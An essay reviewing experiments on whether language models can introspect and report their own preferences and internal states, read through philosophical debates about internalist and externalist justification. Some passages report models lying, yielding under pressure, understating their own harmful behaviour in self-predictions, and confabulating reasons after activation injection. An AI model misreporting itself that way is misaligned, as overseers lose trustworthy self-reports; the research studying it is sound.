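Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed in the same five attributes each time, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five "attribute weights" at random between −100 and 100. These measure how much the character cares about each attribute and should not be confused with the weights inside the model. The character picks the option with the higher score

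U = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

where pᵢ is the attribute weight and xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to make different units comparable. If Macbeth's attribute weights are 40 for floor area and −80 for ceiling height, he will turn down a large condo with high ceilings for a small one with low ceilings, other things being equal.

The models saw 50 choices per character but never the attribute weights. They then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were actually following. Finally, in a fresh context, the researchers asked each model to consider a choice as Macbeth and state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

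Because the preferences are random, common sense doesn't help a model guess them. A model could report that buyers like high ceilings without any information about itself, but Macbeth was just as likely to dislike them. The fresh context matters because the model could otherwise work out the pattern from its earlier choices, much as Gemini judged its temperature from a sentence it had just written.

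A common-sense guess could still be partly right, because a model that has only partly learned Macbeth's random tastes may still follow some ordinary ones. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models and compared their answers with the trained models' preferences. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
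|---|---|---|
| Preferences in choices and target preferences | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model's reports and its own choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports and choices for new characters with no trained preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

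Common sense evidently doesn't explain the third row. The reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. After training on correct reports, the models came close to a correlation of about 0.80, the best result for people that Plunkett and colleagues know of.

The last two rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Nobody had given these characters random tastes, so the models presumably chose a cereal for Jean Valjean by common sense, and they could have used common sense again to describe the choice.

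### Good choices and poor reports

In Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the same design revealed a stage at which a model follows its preferences well but reports them badly. The researchers used Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged, and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the adapter at different points in training. For each checkpoint they calculated

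choice accuracy = corr(preferences shown in choices, target preferences)

report accuracy = corr(preferences shown in choices, reported preferences).

At checkpoint 1000, a 32-billion-parameter model had a choice accuracy of 0.82 and a report accuracy of about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, these had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Between the two checkpoints, the model was trained only on more choices, and nothing in that training rewarded accurate reports.

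Model size affected the accuracy of reports much more than the accuracy of choices. Five models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all eventually reached a choice accuracy of about 0.9. Before training, every model except the smallest reported its preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training on random preferences disrupted this agreement, and only the largest model began to recover it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative report accuracy, meaning their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

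The delay doesn't occur in every training run. The two checkpoints come from a run whose settings the researchers selected from 15 random tries, partly because its reports were good. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma-4, accurate reports again appeared only in the large version, but the reports either improved together with the choices, rather than after them, or didn't improve at all. Several Gemma-4 runs still produced a model that chose well and reported poorly.

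### Where a preference has to be stored

To find out what had changed between the checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive groups of the model's 64 layers and measured how its choices and reports changed. The later checkpoint responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the first one did. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce the report to use it. Because a transformer passes information only from lower layers to higher ones, a preference that first takes effect near the top can change the choice between A and B, but the lower layers that would help describe it can't use it.

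In a second experiment, the researchers tested this idea by controlling which layers they trained. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reported its trained preferences badly when they trained all 40 layers, and markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers left report accuracy near or below zero, so the improvement didn't come simply from adjusting fewer weights. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the researchers chose where the model learned and then saw its reporting change.

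They then asked whether accurate reports draw on the same machinery as the choices. On top of each of the two checkpoints they trained small adapters for single new characters, making 32 matched pairs. All of these models chose well, but only those built on the later checkpoint reported well. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every component of the small adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. If c and r are the two lists of contributions, their similarity is

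c·r / (|c| |r|)

which is 1 when the lists have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most heavily on layer 38. In the others, reporting still peaked at layer 38 but choosing peaked at layer 49.

These contributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also ran a direct test. They switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect.

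The similarity score can't be used to certify an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Across the 100 characters within the early checkpoint, similarity and report accuracy correlated at only about 0.2. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

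### Norman and Nour

Philosophers have long disagreed about people who are reliably right and cannot say why. Norman, the clairvoyant in BonJour's 1980 example, is completely reliable about certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. His clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified because, from Norman's point of view, it is only a hunch.

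Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, answers with a case meant to have the same structure as Norman's. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend, whose father is polite and generous. She leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. Thinking back, she can't find anything he did that would support this, and she would say that she "just knows". He is in fact racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues that she reliably detects. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is justified and that she would lose knowledge by giving it up. If the two cases are alike in the relevant ways, an internalist who uses Norman's case against externalism must also account for Nour's.

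An internalist might reply that Nour saw and heard her host, and that these experiences can be the grounds for her belief. Srinivasan stipulates that Nour detected the cues themselves unconsciously. She adds that another woman who had the same experiences with a merely awkward host would not be justified in her belief, so the experiences can't be what justifies Nour's. An internalist has no reason to accept this verdict, which assumes that people with the same inner lives can differ in justification.

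In *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, Schwarz accepts both original verdicts and explains them by what else the two people know. People often form accurate impressions from cues they can't name, so Nour has no strong reason to distrust hers, but Norman has plenty of reason to distrust his because he knows that people normally learn where someone is through their senses. If Norman's evidence about clairvoyance really were balanced, Schwarz would no longer consider Norman's belief unjustified.

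Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, offers a dilemma. If Nour has at least a rough grasp of her ability to recognise prejudice, as people who have often faced it tend to, internalists can explain why her belief is justified. But if the thought just pops into her head and she has no idea that anyone could be sensitive to racism, Johnson King finds it hard to see why she believes it at all, and doesn't think the belief is well justified.

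### Does the early checkpoint have evidence it cannot access?

Like Nour, the early checkpoint gets Macbeth's choices mostly right but can't report what guides them. Nour admits this, while the checkpoint gives five numbers, most of them misleading, which makes it more like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

Suppose the model's answer expresses a belief that Macbeth would choose condo B. The model can quote some of the grounds for this belief, because the prompt lists the floor area and ceiling height of both condos. It can't report which of these facts count for B and how much. For Alston, a belief's ground includes only the features that actually shaped the belief, as with the two people who see a collie. He doesn't require access to the adequacy of a ground, but a model that can't tell which attributes shaped its belief lacks full access to the ground itself, even if the prompt lists every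 attribute.

The early checkpoint stores a link between ceiling height and Macbeth's choices, much like the knowledge that separates the expert from the novice in Feldman and Conee's woodpecker example. If that stored link is a mental state, a mentalist can count it as part of the model's evidence, but an access internalist can't until the model is able to access it through reflection.

Johnson King's dilemma suggests another way the belief could be justified. The early checkpoint might have information that it is good at choosing for Macbeth, even if it doesn't know what he likes. An experimenter could test this without its five numbers, by asking how likely its choice is to match Macbeth's and checking whether its confidence was higher when it was right. If so, it would be like a woman who trusts her sense of people because it has served her well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy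 describes a less generous option, which some philosophers take with chicken-sexers, who can reliably sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how. On this view, they may have knowledge without justified belief.

At the later checkpoint, Macbeth's target preferences are the same, and the model follows them somewhat better. A reliabilist would therefore say that the model's belief about condo B is now slightly better justified. An access internalist would see a much larger improvement, because the model can now report roughly why Macbeth would choose B. The facts in the prompt haven't changed, and the stored preference has changed mainly in where it is and which of the model's processes can use it.

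The access internalist can defend this verdict by denying that the early state was evidence. A belief about what Macbeth likes should be available for many purposes, including choosing, explaining and correcting a mistake. A state that can only influence a choice between A and B is closer to a habit, or to what Smithies calls a subdoxastic state. The move to earlier layers would then have turned a mechanism into something like a belief, rather than revealing an existing belief. A mentalist can accept this too, so the two checkpoints distinguish the theories only if the early state already counts as mental.

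Whether the early checkpoint lacks access also depends on how the researchers asked their questions. In the main experiments, the models had to answer immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same checkpoints reason first, reports matched choices comparatively well throughout training, without the early collapse. This is arguably the more relevant test, because internalists ask what a believer could find out on reflection. However, the result comes from a single run, and agreement early in training doesn't show that the model was reporting its trained preferences. It may have used common sense for both the choices and the reports once it had time to think.

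### Stored descriptions and present states

Even an accurate report might not come from a model inspecting its own preferences. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to make Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to state the right numbers. Similarly, a recruit at a cautious bank might learn both to turn down risky loans and to call herself cautious. Her description would be true, but she might keep repeating it even if her lending changed.

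*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that a single adapter of the simplest possible kind was enough to produce this kind of self-description, and that adding one fixed direction to the model's activations reproduced the full behavioural effect. Perhaps one such direction can make a model both act boldly and call itself bold, without the model examining how it acts.

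The evidence from Atkinson and colleagues makes it less likely that the description is wholly separate from the preference, at least for the accurate reporters as a group, because their choices and reports share components. But the two could share components without one depending on the other. The best test would be to alter the preference while the model is running and see whether the report changes too. Retraining the model to like high ceilings wouldn't settle the question, because the training might also install a new description.

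*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind on much simpler states, such as the activation of a single artificial neuron, which the researchers could overwrite precisely. They first trained small models to report these values by giving them correct examples. The reports were accurate for natural values, but when the researchers overwrote a value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had apparently learned to use other signals that normally vary with the neuron. Tang and colleagues call this "causal bypass".

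They reduced it by overwriting values during training as well and teaching the model to report the new value. The training minimised

L = w·L_natural + (1 − w)·L_overwritten + β·L_drift

where the first two terms measure errors in reporting natural and overwritten values, the third penalises changes to the model's ordinary output, and w and β set the balance. Reports then followed the overwritten values much more closely and remained accurate for natural ones. The advantage over ordinary training grew on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text. The skill carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

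GPT-4o's reports improved from 0.54 to 0.74, but this result suggests that they could have become more accurate without depending more on the model's preferences. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct reports, which is the kind of training that led to bypass in the smaller models.

An access internalist may not require every report to come from present inspection. A woman who remembers that she prefers quiet flats can cite this preference without feeling it again, and memory counts as reflection. But her memory gives her access to the basis of today's choice only if she still has the preference. The same holds for a model with a stored self-description. It would meet the condition of reach, and its report would correctly name the basis of its choice as long as the description happened to match the preference.

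### Facts in place of preferences

A larger problem with using these experiments to study evidence is that a preference isn't evidence about the world. Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings is evidence about what he would choose, not about how high a ceiling is. But the prompt asks the model to imagine being Macbeth and choose, which may not be the same as predicting his choice. If the answer "B" is a decision rather than a prediction, it can fit his preferences well or badly, but it can't be true and doesn't need evidence.

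Training a model on facts would avoid this problem, and *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) already provides most of the design. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances between "City 50337" and known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and no single example identified the place. The model could often say that the city was Paris, and could answer questions about its country and food, without seeing any of the distances again or reasoning in writing. Other models learned that a coin was biased from individual flips, or learned a function from pairs of numbers. They were unreliable with more complex patterns, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

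Putting the examples in the prompt worked less well than training on them. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins' biases when it had up to 200 examples in its context and couldn't reason in writing. After training, it could often identify them, but the examples were no longer in its context. This puts it in much the same position as Goldman's Sally with her belief about broccoli.

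The missing step is to save checkpoints during such training and look for one that predicts distances accurately but can't name the city. Its stored information about the city's location would plainly be evidence for its predictions, unlike Macbeth's tastes, which are not evidence about condos. An access internalist would have to either say that these predictions are unjustified until the model can report the location, or find some other accessible ground for them, such as well-founded confidence. A reliabilist would already count them as justified.

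Even at such a checkpoint, the model might fit the distances with a formula that doesn't represent the city as Paris, so it would have no hidden belief about Paris to report. Researchers could check by altering the stored location and seeing whether the predicted distances and the named city changed together. If no checkpoint showed the gap, that would suggest that the delay Atkinson and colleagues found is specific to preferences or to their particular training, rather than common to learned information in general.

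Suppose a model has learned to predict heads 70% of the time for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but says the coin is fair when asked. Its predictions would match the coin but conflict with its stated view, which would give it no reason to favour heads.

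## Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider can infer

Suppose the model says instead that the coin lands heads about 70% of the time. Its report now matches its predictions, but that doesn't show the model learned this by reflection, because anyone with a record of its predictions could have said the same. Plunkett and colleagues worked out GPT-4o's preferences for Macbeth in much this way, from 50 of its choices. If the model reached its report as an observer would, it inferred something about itself from public evidence, which internalists don't count as reflection.

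Researchers test this by giving an outsider the same evidence. If the model still describes itself more accurately than the outsider describes it, the model probably has another source of information.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its answer if it were shown "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. If it would answer "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". Models also had to predict whether they would produce an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Asking for a property of the answer prevented the models from simply giving the answer itself. They had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

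Before any training, the models predicted themselves poorly. The researchers then trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. On sets of questions left out of the training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain its lower score. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples.

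Two further results suggest that the models used information missing from their training examples. The examples gave only a model's most likely answer, but Llama also learned to predict how likely its various answers were. On one task, its average calibration error fell from 23.0 to 8.7. The other model, which was trained to predict Llama's answers, had an error of 21.3. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it to predict anything. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

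Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" may first compute "Fuji" internally and then find the "u". Self-simulation would also explain why the advantage disappeared on harder tasks. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they cannot work out a whole story before answering. They also could not detect their own biases towards certain opinions, and the training did not consistently improve their results on broader tests of self-knowledge.

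Like the transparency method, self-simulation can reveal what a model would say the capital of France is, but not the grounds for that answer. The experiment is therefore evidence only that the model has access to its beliefs, or to something like them.

### Models that are nearly the same

GPT-4o might predict Llama badly just because the two models are very different, much as a stranger may guess a woman's answers less well than her sister does, though neither has access to her mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared 21 open models, some of them nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting point.

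In one experiment they used pairs of sentences that differ in a small feature which makes one grammatical and the other not. They measured a model's implicit preference between the two directly from its probabilities:

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked each model outright which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. Call this stated preference M. If model A has special access to its own probabilities, then

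corr(M of A, D of A) > corr(M of A, D of B)

even when B is nearly a copy of A.

The researchers found no such advantage. A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, the preferences matched the model's own probabilities no better than another model's. The result was the same when the models chose which of two words better continued a text. Some of those texts were random strings of words, so the models could not agree just because they all knew the right answer.

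Near-copies make this a demanding test because if two models have almost the same probabilities, an accurate report by one will also fit the other almost perfectly. But the reports didn't fit the models' own probabilities well either. In the grammar experiment, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The models did well on the questions, so they understood them, but they apparently answered from different knowledge of grammar than the knowledge that shapes their sentences. They seem to have little access to their own probabilities when they report on them, whether directly or by inference.

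The two studies are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song, Mahowald and Hu did no training and acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this doesn't show they are explicitly aware of their own processing. This reading fits both studies.

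Later comparisons are also divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. However, the other model always came from a different family, so the advantage could again be due to similarity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-prediction when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict both their own behaviour and the other's. The best recent evidence for privileged access is in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), which describes a model whose behaviour drifted during training. Its descriptions of itself fitted the drifted behaviour better than the behaviour it had learned to describe. An outsider with the same training examples could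 not have known about that change.

### Predicting one's own character

Models do much worse at predicting how they tend to behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often 12 models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or lying. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations, and those of "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between predictions and measured behaviour.

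| What the predictor was given | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 as analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' reports about themselves) |

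The figures for other models' reports are averages of several models' answers, which removes some noise and gives them an advantage. But comparing individual models gives hardly more evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it reported less harmful behaviour than it attributed to AI agents in general.

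These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that was specific to a model as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for which subjects a model found difficult, but reached about 0.97 for whether it followed a company's policies when acting as an agent. So there was often something to know.

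This needn't trouble an access internalist, because people usually can't find out by reflection how often they give in to pressure, and they may do better to ask their friends. But the study shows how a model can produce a plausible self-description without special access, by relying on a general theory of how AI systems behave.

### The dispute over temperature

On Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition, Gemini introspected when it judged its temperature from a sentence it had just written.

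Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he correctly says he has a fever, his bodily state has caused an accurate report, but he has not introspected. They propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. Gemini's method fails this test because anyone can ask Gemini for a sentence and judge it.

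They also repeated the experiment with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, asking for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature was. In a second experiment, a model that judged its own sentence was no more accurate than a different model that read the same sentence and knew what the prompt had asked for, and neither was better than chance.

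The experiments show that the method is poor, but not which definition is right. Comșa and Shanahan also require a report to be accurate, so reports at chance level fail their definition too. The two definitions would give different answers only if a model judged its temperature well from its own text and an outsider judged it equally well. Only the thermometer argument applies to that case, and it is persuasive if the question is whether the man used reflection.

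The third-party standard has an odd consequence too, because it makes whether a system introspects depend on how good outsiders' methods are. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence that was. The model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple probe of its activations was right 99.1% of the time. Song and colleagues could reply that someone with a trained probe has special knowledge, or that the computation a probe requires includes its training. But a probe that required less computation wouldn't change how the model arrived at its own answer, which is what matters to an internalist.

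### Labels drawn from a model's own activations

A model can't rely on general knowledge about chatbots to answer a question about a number that researchers have just computed from its activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", some of which described wrongdoing, and trained a probe to detect the wrongdoing from a model's activations. They labeled each sentence 0 or 1 according to the probe's output. The model then saw a series of labeled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. The researchers based other labels on the directions along which the activations varied most. The models often succeeded, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

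Singh and colleagues show that the models could have succeeded without reading their own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are the kind ones, a model can continue the pattern from the text alone, as a human reader could. To remove this clue, they shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The probe still picked out a definite direction in the model's activations, but that direction no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. For the labels that came from directions of greatest variation, they trained classifiers on the model's representation of the words before its first layer. These classifiers did at least as well as the model, although they had no access to its later activations.

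Their other example is closer to the question about evidence. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model false evidence that contradicted its stored knowledge, such as a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" registered across the model's layers, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from labelled examples. A model that could do this by reflection would have access to the balance between its memory and the testimony in the prompt, which an internalist would want it to have.

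Again, an outsider did at least as well. Llama was right 46% of the time and Gemma 48% when predicting how strongly the stored answer registered. A classifier given only the initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Its input included neither the false evidence nor any indication of a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about well-known things more easily.

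These controls show that success doesn't establish privileged access, but they don't show how the models succeeded. The drop after shuffling is also hard to interpret. A direction that corresponds to nothing is a poor candidate for a belief or an experience, and a person can have access to her reasons even if she can't report an arbitrary combination of her neurons' firing rates. Grounds have content, usually related to what the person has just read or heard. Researchers who remove every clue an outsider could use may also remove what would make the state a ground.

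### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues conclude that a test of introspection must meet two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model forms a representation of its own representation, such as "my answer was a guess", and bases its report on it.

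They think privileged access isn't enough for introspection because everything a model does depends on its activations. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody would call that introspection. They compare an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, with a "reflective" one that can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could be very accurate without representing anything about itself. Binder and colleagues' self-simulation meets the privileged access condition but not the second-order one, since the model may just run its usual computation and then find the second letter of the result.

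### Neurofeedback

Another way to test for privileged access is to keep the text constant. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) adapted a technique in which people watch a circle whose size depends on their brain activity. People can learn to enlarge the circle by trial and error, without being told what its size measures.

The researchers told a model to repeat one sentence exactly for 50 turns while maximising a score. After each turn, they computed the score from a probe that measured, for example, how positively the model registered the sentence. If p is the probe's output, the score was 100p rounded down in one condition, 100 minus that number in another, and random in a third. Someone reading the conversation would see only the repeated sentence and the scores, and couldn't tell what the scores measured. A model that could sense and adjust the relevant state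 should have raised the probe's output in the first condition and lowered it in the second.

Of the 120 comparisons (four models, three sets of sentences, five layers and two measures), 45 showed a statistically significant difference between the two conditions in the expected direction. But the effects were small throughout and inconsistent between models. In the sentiment experiment at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over time in all three conditions, including the one where the model should have lowered it. A follow-up with other models, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), found small but consistent control in three of ten models when the text was fixed.

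Aoki and colleagues point out that success would show privileged access, but a model with such access could still fail. The task requires a model to change its state as well as know about it. Most people can't make themselves believe that Rome is the capital of France, however large the reward, but they still have access to their belief about Paris.

### Whether reflection has to be private

Most access internalists don't require second-order computation in this strong sense. Alston requires that a person be able to access the ground of her belief, but he doesn't specify an inner monitor, and she may find the ground by going back over her reasons. BonJour does require a second-order belief about one's own justification, but a model could form that belief by reasoning, without a mechanism dedicated to inspecting its activations.

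It is harder to drop the requirement of privileged access. Suppose a model diagnoses pre-eclampsia and cites the patient's high blood pressure as its reason, but generates that explanation only from general information about how doctors reason. The explanation may be true, but it would have been the same if the diagnosis had rested on something else. The model has no better basis for it than a stranger who has read the case and a textbook. If this counted as access, a woman would have access to a forgotten reason that she could learn about only from her biographer. Accepting that would mean giving up the internalist idea that justification depends on what is available from the believer's own point of view.

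However, much of what people find by reflection is available to everybody. Anyone can check the partial products that support 347 × 86 = 29,842. A mathematician who has worked through a proof keeps her grounds when she publishes it, and she would keep them even if a neuroscientist invented a scanner that could read her thoughts perfectly. Alston's appeal to the practice of challenging and defending beliefs also counts against requiring grounds to be private, because others can challenge a ground more effectively if they can examine it too.

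A defender of privileged access can accept all of these examples. She can say that what matters is whether the believer can reach her grounds without relying on an observer's evidence, even if observers can reach the same grounds in their own way. The mathematician doesn't need the scanner that the neuroscientist relies on. A woman's identical twin might predict her answers very well by asking herself the same questions, but the twin has to assume that they are alike.

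This seems the better reading of internalism, and it makes comparing the model's performance with an outsider's less important. Outperforming the outsider is good evidence that a model has its own access to the information, but a model that only matches the outsider may have such access too. A more direct test is to change the ground without changing the text and check whether the model's report also changes. An outsider who reads only the text would have no reason to change their answer.

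Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues inserted an activation pattern for a false answer, such as "Rome", without changing the prompt. The model then reported that the false answer was stronger and the stored one weaker, which they take as evidence that the model monitors its beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may have been computing its report from the two names all along, and that the insertion merely disturbed this computation. If so, the report reflected how the model represented the name "Rome", not how far it believed the claim about Rome. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers would have to strengthen the belief without changing how the model represents the name.

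## Noticing a concept inserted into a model's activations

A model's report about "Rome" is hard to interpret after a pattern for "Rome" has been inserted into its activations, because the pattern could have changed the report directly. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking the model whether a concept was inserted instead of asking about the concept itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey inserted patterns for concepts such as "bread" into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A pattern for "bread" might well make the model write about bread, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model answer "yes" to that question.

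### How concept injection works

The experimenter first needs a pattern that stands for the concept. Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied, and did the same for other words. If a is the vector for the request about bread and ā is the average for the others, then

v = a − ā

is roughly what distinguishes bread from other topics. He made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words in this way. They are only approximate, since v may also carry meanings that the experimenter didn't intend.

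In the test, the experimenter tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. He then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. On an injection trial, software adds v, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On a control trial, it adds nothing. The prompt is the same on both kinds of trial, so no one could tell them apart by reading it.

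### What counts as noticing

Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness, three of which are accuracy, grounding and internality. A model's description of its state is accurate if it is true. It is grounded if it depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so is accurate but not grounded. Internality requires the state to influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Gemini doesn't meet this criterion when it judges its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote about elephants.

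The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and continues with "love" because of the stimulation. The report is true and has the right sort of cause, but the model had not represented its own state before it wrote the word. Lindsey's criterion requires the model to represent the thought as a thought before reporting it. He uses a yes-or-no question to test for this, because a tendency to say "love" won't produce a "yes" unless something in the model converts that tendency into the answer. This evidence is indirect, and he doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

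The timing of the report also matters, because a model that has already written "bread" can read the word back, see that it doesn't belong in the conversation and infer that someone injected it. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said it had found an injected thought about amphitheatres. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to notice a thought before naming the concept, named it correctly and wrote coherently.

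### One success in five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models when Lindsey ran these tests in 2025, did best. They succeeded on about 20% of injection trials when he injected the concept at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 control trials, they never claimed to notice a thought.

Models usually failed to detect weak injections. Strong injections dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" reported a faint speck of dust. Sometimes the concept appeared even in a denial, as when a model injected with "ocean" wrote that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When it succeeded, it often added that the thought felt artificial or intrusive, but the experiment does not show whether these details were true.

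An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, or less sure of its usual "no". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. A model injected with the concept of bread might also say yes because that lets it talk about bread. But when Lindsey told the model it could discuss any concept after answering no, it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

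Opus 4.1 did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes more often with an injection (42%) than without one (20%), but only 2 of its 50 replies gave any sign that it had detected the concept.

### Words put in a model's mouth

In another test, Lindsey injected a concept without asking the model to look for it. Users can write part of a model's reply, and the model then continues as if the words were its own. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote in the unrelated answer "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. He then repeated the test but added the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. This time the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread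 had come to mind.

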